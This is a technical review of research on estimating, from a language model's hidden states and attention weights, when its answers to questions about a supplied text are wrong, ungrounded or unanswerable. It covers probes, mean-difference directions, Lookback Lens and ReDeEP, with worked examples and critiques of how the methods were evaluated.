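# Estimating from a language model's hidden states when its answers from a supplied text are unreliable

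## Answering from a supplied text, and what uncertainty means there

Contextual question answering is the task of answering a question from a text supplied with it. The user may paste in the text, or a search system may fetch it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In closed-book question answering, the model gets only the question and has to rely on its parametric knowledge, which is the knowledge stored in its weights during training. Supplying a text should prevent most errors, since the model no longer has to remember the answer, but many remain. One line of research tries to detect these errors by using the numbers a model computes while answering to estimate whether the answer is likely to be wrong.

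Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks, "How many days' notice do I have to give before moving out?" The lease requires sixty days from the tenant and ninety from the landlord. A model that answers "thirty" has probably ignored the lease and used a common rule from its training data. A model that answers "ninety" has used the lease but misread it. If the lease had no notice clause, the right reply would be that it sets no notice period, and a model that still gave a number would have made it up. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, list similar problems for systems that fetch their own texts, and add that the search may return irrelevant or misleading passages, so that even a model that reads them carefully gives a wrong answer.

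Strong models still make such errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* benchmark tests models on questions about documents of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments). As of December 2026, the top model, Kimi K3 (Max), scored 88.7%, getting about one question in nine wrong. The questions are deliberately hard, and the error rate includes all kinds of failure.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured separately how well 35 open-weight models find facts in a text and how often they invent answers that it doesn't contain. Most of these models are well behind the current best. Roig generated the documents from a database, so it was known in advance which questions had answers and what those answers were. With 32,000 tokens of text, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of the unanswerable questions, and other top-tier models to 5–7%.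 At 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented answers to more than 10%. Some models that were good at finding facts still invented answers often. One large Qwen3 model scored about 89% overall but invented answers to more than a fifth of the unanswerable questions.

### Hidden states, probes and directions

A language model passes a vector, or list of numbers, for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Llama 2 7B, a small model that many of the early studies used, has 32 layers, and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

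After the last layer the model compares the hidden state $h$ with a vocabulary matrix $W$, which has one row $w_i$ for each token the model could write next. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the probability of token $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(w_i \cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j \cdot h)}.$$

The final hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token. Hidden states from earlier layers can contain information that doesn't affect those probabilities, which is the main reason for reading them.

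A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ and predicts some property, such as whether the sentence so far is true. A linear probe computes $\sigma(v \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. To fit one, a researcher collects hidden states from examples with known labels and adjusts $v$ and $b$ until the predictions match the labels. The fitted vector $v$ is a direction whose dot product with a hidden state measures how strongly the property is present. For example, if $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $v = (1, 0, 2)$, the dot product is 3.

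A direction can also come from somewhere other than right-or-wrong labels. One can run a model under two opposite instructions and subtract the hidden states. This matters when labels are scarce, because a linear probe on 4,096 numbers has 4,097 weights to set, and a few hundred labelled answers leave most of that freedom unused. (Some detectors, such as Lookback Lens, skip hidden states and read the attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each earlier token.)

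Azaria and Mitchell (2023) introduced an early and widely copied probe, SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They assembled 6,084 short true and false sentences on six topics. Most came from tables of facts, with false ones made by swapping in a value from another row, such as giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They fed each sentence to a model, recorded a hidden state, and trained a small network to label the sentence true or false from that state. The network is nonlinear, with three layers of 256, 128 and 64 units and about 1.1 million weights.

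Azaria and Mitchell always tested their classifier on a topic left out of its training. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave about 54%, barely better than chance. The best layers were around the middle of the model.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* and got almost the same numbers. When they made the sentences harder by choosing false values that were plausible to the model, the probe's accuracy at Llama 2's best layer fell to between 74% and 77%. When they replaced the template sentences with the models' own answers to trivia questions, and trained and tested the probe on those, average accuracy was between 55% and 60% at every layer.

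That last test is harsh. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right in about half of ten attempts, so the probe could not use a question's difficulty as a clue, though in ordinary use that clue is legitimate. But the original test was too easy, because its false sentences included claims that zebras fly. The 83% looks like a poor guide to how well such a probe would do on a model's real answers.

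The original SAPLMA also takes no account of a supplied text, because Azaria and Mitchell wanted to judge whether a statement is true regardless of what passage the model had been reading. Later researchers retrain the same network on answers to questions about documents and use it as a baseline. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025) did so with 256 labelled answers in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*.

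### What a score is supposed to predict

Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge or ability. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even for a perfect model. If the tenant asks "What do I have to do before moving out?", the lease may list five duties, and a correct answer could start with any of them. A model with no epistemic uncertainty about the lease will still spread its probability over several openings. An error detector should ignore that spread and respond only to the epistemic part. Bakman and colleagues write total uncertainty as the sum of the two and observe that most published scores are implicitly meant to estimate the epistemic part.

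Inventing a notice period for the lease with the missing clause is an epistemic failure, because a perfect model would recognise that the lease doesn't give one and say so. The uncertainty can seem aleatoric because nobody could learn the period from the lease.

"Wrong" also has more than one meaning here. An answer is correct if it is true, and grounded if the text supports it. A question is answerable if the text contains an answer. If the lease has no notice clause and local law sets thirty days, a model that answers "thirty" is correct, but its answer is not grounded and the question is unanswerable from the lease. If a typing error in the lease changed "sixty" to "six", the answer "six" is grounded but incorrect. A detector fitted to one of these targets and tested on another can look much better or worse than it is.

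The labels also come from different sources. Correctness labels usually start from a gold answer written by the dataset's creators. Comparing strings is crude, since "5" does not match "five", so many researchers now give a second language model the question, the gold answer and the model's answer, and ask it whether the model's answer is correct. Bakman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, and Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata used Qwen2-72B.

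For groundedness, human annotators can mark the unsupported parts of an answer. A cheaper option is a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, a method from the company Vectara in which a model judges answers using a pool of human-annotated errors. Answerability labels mostly come from how the question was written. Annotators write questions they know the passage doesn't answer, or, as in Roig's study, the generator leaves the fact out of the documents.

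Some work deliberately combines correctness and groundedness in one target. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata train a small model to predict how useful a passage is. The training label is the average of correctness (0 or 1) and an NLI score for groundedness (0 to 1), so a correct answer from memory and a wrong answer that the passage supports both score near 0.5. This may not matter for ranking passages, but a user who sees a middling score can't tell which case applies.

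### Measuring how good a score is

Researchers mostly report AUROC and the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). In a made-up example, five answers have uncertainty scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The answers at 0.9 and 0.6 are wrong, and the rest are right.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and three right answers score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.6 against 0.7, so AUROC is about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

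PRR is based on how the accuracy of the remaining answers changes as a system withholds its most uncertain answers one by one.

| Answers withheld | Accuracy of the rest, withholding by score | Withholding wrong answers first | Withholding at random (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

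Summed over the rows, withholding answers by the score gains 1.02 over random withholding, and perfect withholding gains 1.35. PRR is the ratio of the first gain to the second, about 0.75, which many papers report as 75. PRR is negative when the score withholds right answers before wrong ones. Implementations differ in how much of the curve they include, so PRR values from different papers may not be comparable.

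Both numbers depend only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten changes neither. A method can therefore have an excellent AUROC without indicating what score should separate the answers to show from the answers to withhold.

Most of the test questions come from four datasets. Qasper has questions about scientific papers, written by people who had read only the title and abstract. HotpotQA has questions that require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. NarrativeQA has questions about whole stories, and 13.3% of its examples in Bakman and colleagues' tests exceed 32,000 tokens. RAGTruth contains nearly 18,000 responses that language models wrote from supplied texts, in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. Its labels are for groundedness, while the other three datasets include gold answers and so are suited to testing correctness.

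### Scores that need no hidden states

Any method that reads hidden states has to beat simpler rivals, which work from the model's output or pass the job to another model.

- Perplexity is $\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_t\right)$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$ of its $N$-token answer. It is low when the model found every token likely.
- Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups.
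- SAR also samples several answers, but gives more weight to the tokens that matter for the meaning and to the samples that agree with the others.
- MiniCheck is a small separate model trained to check whether a text supports a claim.
- A prompted judge is a language model that gets the text and the answer and has to say whether one supports the other.

The scores based on output probabilities and sampling were developed on closed-book questions. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested these scores on questions asked with and without a supplied document. They used 3,000 questions from each of three datasets and sampled ten answers to each question in each condition from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

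The uncertainty scores fell on average when the model was given any document, relevant or not. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure people and things, the average semantic entropy for Llama 2 was 4.86 with no document, 4.37 with a deliberately irrelevant one and 3.19 with one that contained the answer. The effect was stronger for Mistral, where a score that roughly counts the distinct meanings among the sampled answers fell from 4.18 with no document to 1.08 with either an irrelevant or a relevant one. Some of that agreement could come from Mistral saying all ten times that the passage doesn't contain the answer, which would be sensible, but the score would be just as low if it repeated the same wrong answer ten times.

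Soudani and colleagues then proposed five axioms for how uncertainty should change when a model is given a text, assuming the text is accurate and consistent. Their running example is the name of Manchester United's stadium, Old Trafford. The last column below gives Llama 2's semantic entropy on PopQA, without and with a document.

| Answer without the text, then with it | What the text does | Uncertainty should | Measured |
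|---|---|---|---|
| Old Trafford, Old Trafford | supports the answer | fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| Wembley, Wembley | contradicts the answer | rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| Wembley, Old Trafford | supports the new answer | fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| Old Trafford, Wembley | contradicts the new answer | rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| the same answer twice | has no bearing on it | stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

Semantic entropy falls where it should but doesn't rise where it should. A score that simply dropped whenever the model was given a relevant-looking document would show the same pattern. The other scores behave in much the same way. The last row covers only the questions where the model kept its answer. Its figure rose slightly, even though irrelevant documents lowered the average over all questions.

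For the two "rise" rows, Soudani and colleagues treated wrong answers as contradicted by the text without checking that the retrieved passage did contradict them. If the passage was merely irrelevant, there is no reason to require a rise. The groups are also small. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 73 PopQA questions for the case where the model keeps a wrong answer. But the same two axioms also failed when Soudani and colleagues used an NLI classifier to look for actual contradictions, so the finding probably holds, at least for these two rather old models.

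Their repair is to multiply each score $U$ by a correction,

$$U_{\text{cal}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U, \qquad \alpha = k_1 E(r_1, r_2) + k_2 R(c, q, r_1) + k_3 R(c, q, r_2).$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the answers without and with the text, $E$ measures whether they agree, and $R$ measures how well the text $c$ supports an answer to the question $q$. With MiniCheck as $R$, the best constants $k_1$ to $k_4$ were 0.05, 0.05, 0.90 and 1.20. With these values, the uncertainty is multiplied by 0.2 when the answer is unchanged and fully supported, and by 1.2 when the answer changed and the text supports neither version. For Llama 2, this adjustment raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA.

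Soudani and colleagues credit the axioms for this gain, but the results support this only in part. When the model kept a wrong answer, semantic entropy rose as it should in 34% of cases on Natural Questions before the correction and 33% after it, and on PopQA the share did not change. Because $k_3$ is much larger than $k_1$ and $k_2$, nearly all of the correction comes from MiniCheck's output for the final answer. The output-based scores seem to have lacked a direct measure of whether the text supports the answer. Adding one in this way requires a second run of the model without the text and several calls to separate checking models, whereas the hidden states are already available once the model has written its answer.

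## Directions that mark a question as unanswerable from its passage

Detecting whether a text contains any answer to a question is simpler than detecting whether it supports a particular answer. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model's hidden states still represent a question as unanswerable when the model invents an answer to it.

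### The 2023 probe

Slobodkin and colleagues used three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters (Flan-T5-xxl, Flan-UL2 and OPT-IML) and three datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, including plausible questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. For Natural Questions, they made unanswerable examples by pairing a question with a similar paragraph from the same article. MuSiQue questions need facts from several paragraphs, and the unanswerable versions replace at least one of those paragraphs with a similar one.

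They first compared a prompt that only asked for an answer with one that added a hint telling the model what to reply if the question was unanswerable. They then fitted a linear probe to the last layer's hidden state at the first generated token, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions from each dataset.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions marked unanswerable that are unanswerable) and recall (the share of unanswerable questions that are marked). Each range covers the three models. The last column gives the score for marking every question unanswerable, which depends only on the share of unanswerable questions in each test set.

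| Dataset | Model's reply, plain prompt | Model's reply, with hint | Probe, plain prompt | Marking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 | 81.6 |
| MuSiQue | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 | 57.4 |

With the plain prompt, the models gave an answer to nearly every question in Natural Questions and MuSiQue, yet the probe could identify most of the unanswerable questions from the same runs. The Natural Questions result is less impressive than it looks, because 69% of the test questions are unanswerable. On two of the three datasets, adding one sentence to the prompt worked about as well as the probe, but that sentence also lowered F1 on answerable questions by 8.3% on average.

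Slobodkin and colleagues also projected the hidden states onto the three directions in which they varied most and plotted them. Unanswerable questions that the model had wrongly answered lay apart from the answerable ones, between them and the unanswerable ones it had correctly identified. This suggests that even when the model answered, its hidden states encoded that the passage lacked an answer, but too weakly to change the output. A three-dimensional plot is weak evidence by itself, but the MuSiQue row supports this interpretation. The models identified so few unanswerable questions there that most of the ones the probe found must be questions they had answered.

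To test whether the model uses this information, they edited Flan-UL2's hidden state at the first generated token so that no linear classifier could recover answerability from it. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 of the model's own replies fell from 50.1 to 31.2. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the edit did some other damage.

When they tested each probe on the other two datasets, its F1 fell but stayed well above that of a probe on the first layer, which has no access to context. This is a weak comparison, because the first-layer probes scored between 15 and 48, worse than marking everything unanswerable. *Knowing When Not to Answer*, a replication by Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), provides stronger evidence. It used six recent open-weight models and balanced sets of 600 questions. Probes fitted on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse,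 had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90, where AUROC here is the chance that an unanswerable question scores higher than an answerable one. A classifier based on word frequencies scored 0.48 on their version of MuSiQue, so the probes were not just detecting differences in vocabulary.

### Subtracting two averages

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, replaced the trained classifier with a subtraction. For each layer $\ell$ and token position $p$, they averaged the hidden states of $M$ unanswerable and $N$ answerable examples and took the difference:

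$$v_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_{\ell,p}^{(j)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\ell,p}^{(i)}.$$

The positions they considered are the few formatting tokens between the end of the user's message and the start of the reply, by which point the model has processed both passage and question. (The Feature-Gaps method, covered later, subtracts hidden states from contrasting prompts instead.)

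This gives one candidate direction per layer and position. To choose among them, Lavi and colleagues added each candidate to the hidden state at its own layer and position and let the model continue. The prompt had told the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage held no answer, so they measured how likely the first token of that word, "un", became. If $p_{\text{un}}^{(k)}$ is its probability on example $k$, the steering score over $K$ examples is

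$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\frac{p_{\text{un}}^{(k)}}{1-p_{\text{un}}^{(k)}}.$$

The chosen direction is the candidate with the highest $\psi$. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct it always came from layer 16 of 32 at the last token, and for Gemma-3-12B-IT it came from layer 26 or 27 of 48. A new question's score is the dot product of its hidden state with the chosen direction after that direction is scaled to length 1.

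The method used 2,000 labelled questions per dataset, half of them unanswerable. Of these, 1,200 were for computing the averages and 800 were for choosing the direction and setting a threshold. Choosing the direction doesn't use the labels, but setting the threshold does.

Lavi and colleagues tested the method on the three datasets from the 2023 study and on RepLiQA, which has questions about invented documents that a model can't have memorised. When they fitted and tested the direction on the same dataset, its average F1 over both classes was 83.7 for Llama and 82.4 for Gemma. A logistic-regression classifier did better, at 86.5 and 87.8. Both methods beat prompting, even when the prompt included an instruction to abstain.

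On datasets not used for fitting, the direction outperformed the classifier by 1.8 to 11.9 points on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and Natural Questions, but did worse by 8.4 to 12.2 points on MuSiQue. The poor result on MuSiQue came mostly from the threshold. With the direction and threshold from SQuAD 2.0, Llama's scores correctly classified 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but only 16.4% of the answerable ones. With a new threshold, these figures became 76.7% and 77.2%. Resetting the threshold raised the average F1 over all dataset pairs from 72.6 to 82.3.

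With the reset threshold, the direction was significantly more accurate than the classifier in 11 of 12 transfers for Llama and 10 of 12 for Gemma. That comparison favours the direction, because Lavi and colleagues set its new threshold with labelled questions from the target dataset and didn't do the same for the classifier. With the original thresholds, the direction was more accurate in 7 of 12 transfers for each model.

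Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, later avoided the extra labels by using the median score on the new dataset as the threshold. They computed mean-difference directions for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA and two versions of MuSiQue. Accuracy was 82.5% on the dataset used for fitting and 80.2% on the others. As alternatives, they trained a small update to the model's weights, whose accuracy fell from 91.2% on the fitting dataset to 68.9% on the others, and a network that edits the model's hidden states, whose accuracy fell from 84.2% to 67.8%.

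Asking the model whether the passage was sufficient scored 71.3% on average. It scored 85.6% on SQuAD 2.0 and 87.0% on RepLiQA but barely beat chance on the two versions of MuSiQue, whose questions combine several facts. On SQuAD 2.0, directions from the other datasets did slightly worse than asking. So most of the direction's advantage over asking comes from questions like MuSiQue's.

The median is also a convenient threshold only because exactly half the test questions were unanswerable. If 5 questions in 100 were unanswerable, it would still mark 50, and at least 45 of those would be answerable. Kamiński and colleagues also had trouble with a threshold fixed in advance. In the two models they examined for this, a probe fitted on other datasets marked 94–99% of maths problems unanswerable and none of the SQuAD questions. Across four models, a system that abstained when the probe marked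 a question unanswerable behaved correctly 5 to 9 percentage points less often than one given a one-line instruction to abstain.

### Why the cruder direction may transfer better

The mean difference ignores how much hidden states vary within each class. A better detector for a given dataset gives less weight to directions in which the classes are widely spread. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, write a whole family of detectors as

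$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes and $I$ is the identity matrix. A large $\lambda$ gives back the mean difference, and a small one corrects fully for the spread. Some $\lambda$ is necessary here, since 1,200 examples are too few for a 4,096-by-4,096 covariance matrix to have an inverse.

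A made-up case with two coordinates shows the trade-off. Suppose the class means differ by $(2, 1)$ and the variances within each class are 4 and 0.25. The mean-difference direction is $(2, 1)$, and the fully corrected one is $(0.5, 4)$, which relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because it is less noisy. Now suppose that the second coordinate reflects a quirk of how one dataset's authors wrote unanswerable questions, and that a new dataset lacks it. With normally distributed scores, the AUROCs are:

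| | Mean difference | Corrected for spread |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| New dataset, second cue absent | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Lavi and colleagues found the same reversal, as did Luo and colleagues. The reversal doesn't prove the cause, because a quirk could equally well be in the noisy coordinate, and then the corrected direction would transfer better.

Sadeghi and Becker also compared detection with steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state to change the model's output. For truthfulness and sentiment, different directions worked best for detection and steering in all three models they tested, and the best steering directions tended to be closer to the mean difference. The split was less clear for a direction meaning "unknown", which is closer to answerability. Lavi and colleagues chose their direction by how well it steered, so it may not be the best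 detector.

When they added their direction at strength 2, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At strength −2, the rates were 19.4% and 2.0%. This is good evidence that the direction affects whether the models abstain, though some of the effect is due to how they chose it, because they had picked the direction for raising the probability of "un" and ran this test on the same validation questions. It is weaker evidence that the direction represents a gap in the passage, because a direction that represented a general tendency to abstain would also raise abstention on both kinds of question.

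Some of the detector's apparent errors come from wrong labels in the data. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions and attributed 53 of the errors to the direction and 26 to wrong labels. For example, a question about the ileum's location is labeled unanswerable, even though the answer, the last part of the small intestine, is in its passage.

### Answerable questions answered wrongly

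If a model is asked for the tenant's notice period in a lease and gives the landlord's instead, the unanswerability score should be low, because the lease contains the answer. A more accurate score would be even less likely to flag this error.

Take a perfect score, 1 for every unanswerable question and 0 for every answerable one. Among answerable questions, each wrong answer ties with each right one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC for detecting errors is 0.5, the same as guessing. On a mixed set the figure can look respectable. Suppose the model always gives an answer, and any answer to an unanswerable question counts as wrong. If a share $u$ of all wrong answers comes from unanswerable questions, then

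$$\text{AUROC} = u \cdot 1 + (1-u)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{1+u}{2}.$$

When half the errors come from unanswerable questions, the AUROC is 0.75, even though the score can't detect misreadings. A benchmark's mix of questions can therefore make an answerability detector look like a general error detector.

Real scores behave much like this ideal one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) fitted a direction using only unanswerable questions and answerable ones that the model got right, leaving out the answerable questions it got wrong. In all five models tested, the direction grouped these wrongly answered questions with the correctly answered ones. It separated them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98, but from correctly answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.60–0.70. The samples were small, at most 300 questions per model, and had no passages. The unanswerable questions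 were ones with no settled answer, and a classifier given only the wording could identify them with an AUROC of 0.87. The result would be more convincing if it were repeated with supplied texts.

The hidden state may still contain information about whether an answer is correct. A probe that Wagner trained directly on correctness reached 0.88 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.59 on the smaller Qwen2.5-3B.

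How much this blind spot matters depends on the model. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classifies 2,588 failures by small models on questions whose passage contained the answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, 61% were replies with no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals. An answerability score should be low in all these cases. *IRB* (2026), which tests stronger models, describes frontier models as already highly reliable readers when the search returns the right text. For those models, gaps in the text probably account for more of the remaining errors, at least with short passages.

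An answerability score can also lead a system to reject correct answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question can be drawn from the information in it, whether or not that answer is true. The leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. They recalled some of these answers from memory, guessed some on yes-or-no questions, and reached others by combining a fact from the passage with what they already knew. To decide which answers to reject, Joren and colleagues combined a sufficiency label with the model's own rating of its confidence. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models.

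### Gaps and conflicts in the training data

A model that answers from memory can also lack the information it needs. *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes two probes to decide what a system should do before it has fetched any text. The first estimates how often a fact occurs in the model's training data, with few occurrences meaning insufficient knowledge. The second estimates how evenly the data is split between competing versions of the fact. If version $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the occurrences, the second probe's target is the entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log q_i$, which is zero when there is only one version.

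Their examples are both football coaches. The coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small club, may hardly appear in the training data, so the system should search. Chelsea has had several coaches in recent years, all widely covered, so the system should use more computation to reason about which one is current. But low entropy doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If a former coach appears a thousand times in the data and the new one ten times, the entropy is close to zero and the dominant answer is out of date.

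Dey and colleagues have so far published the design of these probes but no results. Their preliminary experiment, with Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, used two existing output-based scores to decide when to search. With semantic entropy, the system did 5.9% better than the model alone and 3.3% better than searching every time. With a score based on token-level entropy, the gains were 4.7% and 2.1%. These gains support searching selectively, but they don't show that hidden states can predict the counts or the conflicts. Even if the probes work, they would measure what the model is likely to remember about a question, not whether a passage fetched later contains the answer or whether the model will read it correctly.

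## Measuring whether an answer draws on the text or on memory

A model can get an answerable question wrong by answering from memory. For example, it might give the tenant the common thirty-day notice period instead of the lease's sixty. Several detectors try to catch this error by estimating how much an answer draws on the supplied text and how much on knowledge stored in the model's parameters.

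The clearest cases are knowledge conflicts, in which the text contradicts what the model learned. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du et al., 2024) gives the example of a prompt that says the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital. A model can answer "London" from the text or "Paris" from memory, and earlier studies found that models answer from the text on some questions and from memory on others.

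Reliance on memory is a warning sign when the text is correct and the question depends on it. The training data probably doesn't include the tenant's lease, so a notice period recalled from memory would match the lease only by luck. The three detectors below assume that the text is correct and relevant. Even when it is, they can miss misreadings, such as giving the landlord's notice period instead of the tenant's, because a model that misreads the lease is still drawing on it.

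### Where the model looks

Each layer of a language model contains several attention heads. Before the model writes a token, each head spreads a total weight of 1 over the earlier tokens, and these weights set how much information it carries over from each. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compare the weight on the supplied text with the weight on the answer so far. If the text has $N$ tokens and the model has already written $t-1$, the lookback ratio of one head is

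$$\text{LR}_t = \frac{A_{\text{text}}}{A_{\text{text}} + A_{\text{new}}}, \qquad A_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{text}} \alpha_i, \qquad A_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{j \in \text{new}} \alpha_j,$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight on a token.

Suppose a head puts 60% of its attention on a text of 1,000 tokens and 40% on the 20 tokens written so far. The average attention per token is 0.0006 for the text and 0.02 for the answer, so the ratio, which is the text's average divided by the sum of the two, is 0.03. If the text has only 100 tokens and the split is the same, the ratio is 0.23. The feature depends on the length of the text as well as on how the head divides its attention, so long passages may produce values unlike those used to fit a classifier on short ones.

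Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of the answer and fitted a logistic regression to the resulting 1,024 numbers, one for each head in Llama 2 7B. For labelled data, they had GPT-4o mark the unsupported parts of 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to Natural Questions. On 70 summaries, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o 97% of the time. The model computes the attention weights anyway, so the classifier adds almost no running time.

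*LEMON* (2026), a later paper on monitoring models through their attention maps, summarizes the idea that a token is more likely to be unsupported if the model attends mainly to its own earlier output while writing it. But the fitted classifier gives some heads negative weights, so their attention to the answer so far counts as a sign that the answer is supported. When Chuang and colleagues fitted the classifier on question answering and tested it on summaries, its AUROC was 0.85 with all heads, 0.75 with only the 100 most positive heads, and 0.74 with only the 100 most negative. They suggest that the negative heads help keep an answer consistent with itself.

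The original Lookback Lens paper does not report results on RAGTruth. In its easier test, each stretch of text was either wholly supported or wholly unsupported. Lookback Lens had an AUROC of 0.85 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 0.82 in the other direction. A classifier fitted on layer-28 hidden states with the same labels scored 0.84 and 0.85, so neither was clearly better. In the more realistic test, the classifiers scored chunks of eight tokens. Lookback Lens then reached 0.66 in both directions, and the hidden-state classifier reached 0.58 and 0.59. When trained and tested on the same task, the hidden-state classifier did better, scoring 0.95–0.97 compared with 0.85–0.87 for Lookback Lens. The attention ratios used by Lookback Lens transferred better between tasks in the realistic test, but 0.66 is a weak result for a detector.

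Chuang and colleagues also used a linear regression to map the heads of Llama 2 13B onto those of the smaller model, then applied the classifier to the 13B model without refitting it. AUROC on the easier test was 0.74 in one direction and 0.78 in the other, compared with 0.84 in both for a classifier fitted on the 13B model itself.

### What the model does with what it looks at

A model can attend to the right passage and still write something else. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examined responses in which Llama 2 7B had made unsupported statements. GPT-4o judged that the attention had picked out the right part of the text in 77.5% of these responses. ReDeEP therefore uses attention only to find the relevant tokens, then checks whether the token the model writes resembles them.

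For each head, the method takes the 10% of text tokens with the most attention and averages their last-layer hidden states into a vector $e$. If $x_n$ is the last-layer hidden state of the current token, the external context score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \frac{e \cdot x_n}{\|e\|\,\|x_n\|}.$$

The parametric knowledge score concerns the other main part of each layer, the feed-forward network, where earlier research had located much of a model's stored knowledge. ReDeEP applies the vocabulary matrix to the hidden state before and after this network, a technique known as the logit lens, which turns each state into a set of next-token probabilities $q$. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

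$$\mathcal{P}_n = \text{JSD}\big(q(x_{\text{before}}),\, q(x_{\text{after}})\big).$$

A high value means the feed-forward network changed the prediction a lot, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign that it added something from memory. But the network could also change a prediction for other reasons, and they call both scores intuitive proxies.

The final score for a response of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=1}^{T}\Big(\alpha\sum_{l \in F}\mathcal{P}_n^{l} - \beta\sum_{(l,h) \in A}\mathcal{E}_n^{l,h}\Big),$$

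where $F$ is a chosen set of layers and $A$ a chosen set of heads. (A second version compares whole chunks of text and response, with the help of a separate embedding model.) Choosing the layers, heads and weights takes labelled responses. Sun and colleagues looked for suitable parts in RAGTruth's human-labelled training set and tuned the settings on a validation set. The best settings differed widely: one head and 10 layers for Llama 2 7B, two heads and 17 layers for Llama 2 13B, three heads and 30 layers for Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B has only 32 layers, so its "knowledge" layers are hardly a special group.

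In the token-level version, most of the performance comes from the context score. On RAGTruth, the context score alone had AUROCs of 0.72, 0.80 and 0.73 for the three models, while the memory score alone had 0.70, 0.72 and 0.61. Combining the two gave only slightly higher AUROCs than the context score alone, at 0.73, 0.82 and 0.75. Adding the memory score helped more in the chunk version, where it raised the AUROC for Llama 2 13B from 0.72 to 0.82.

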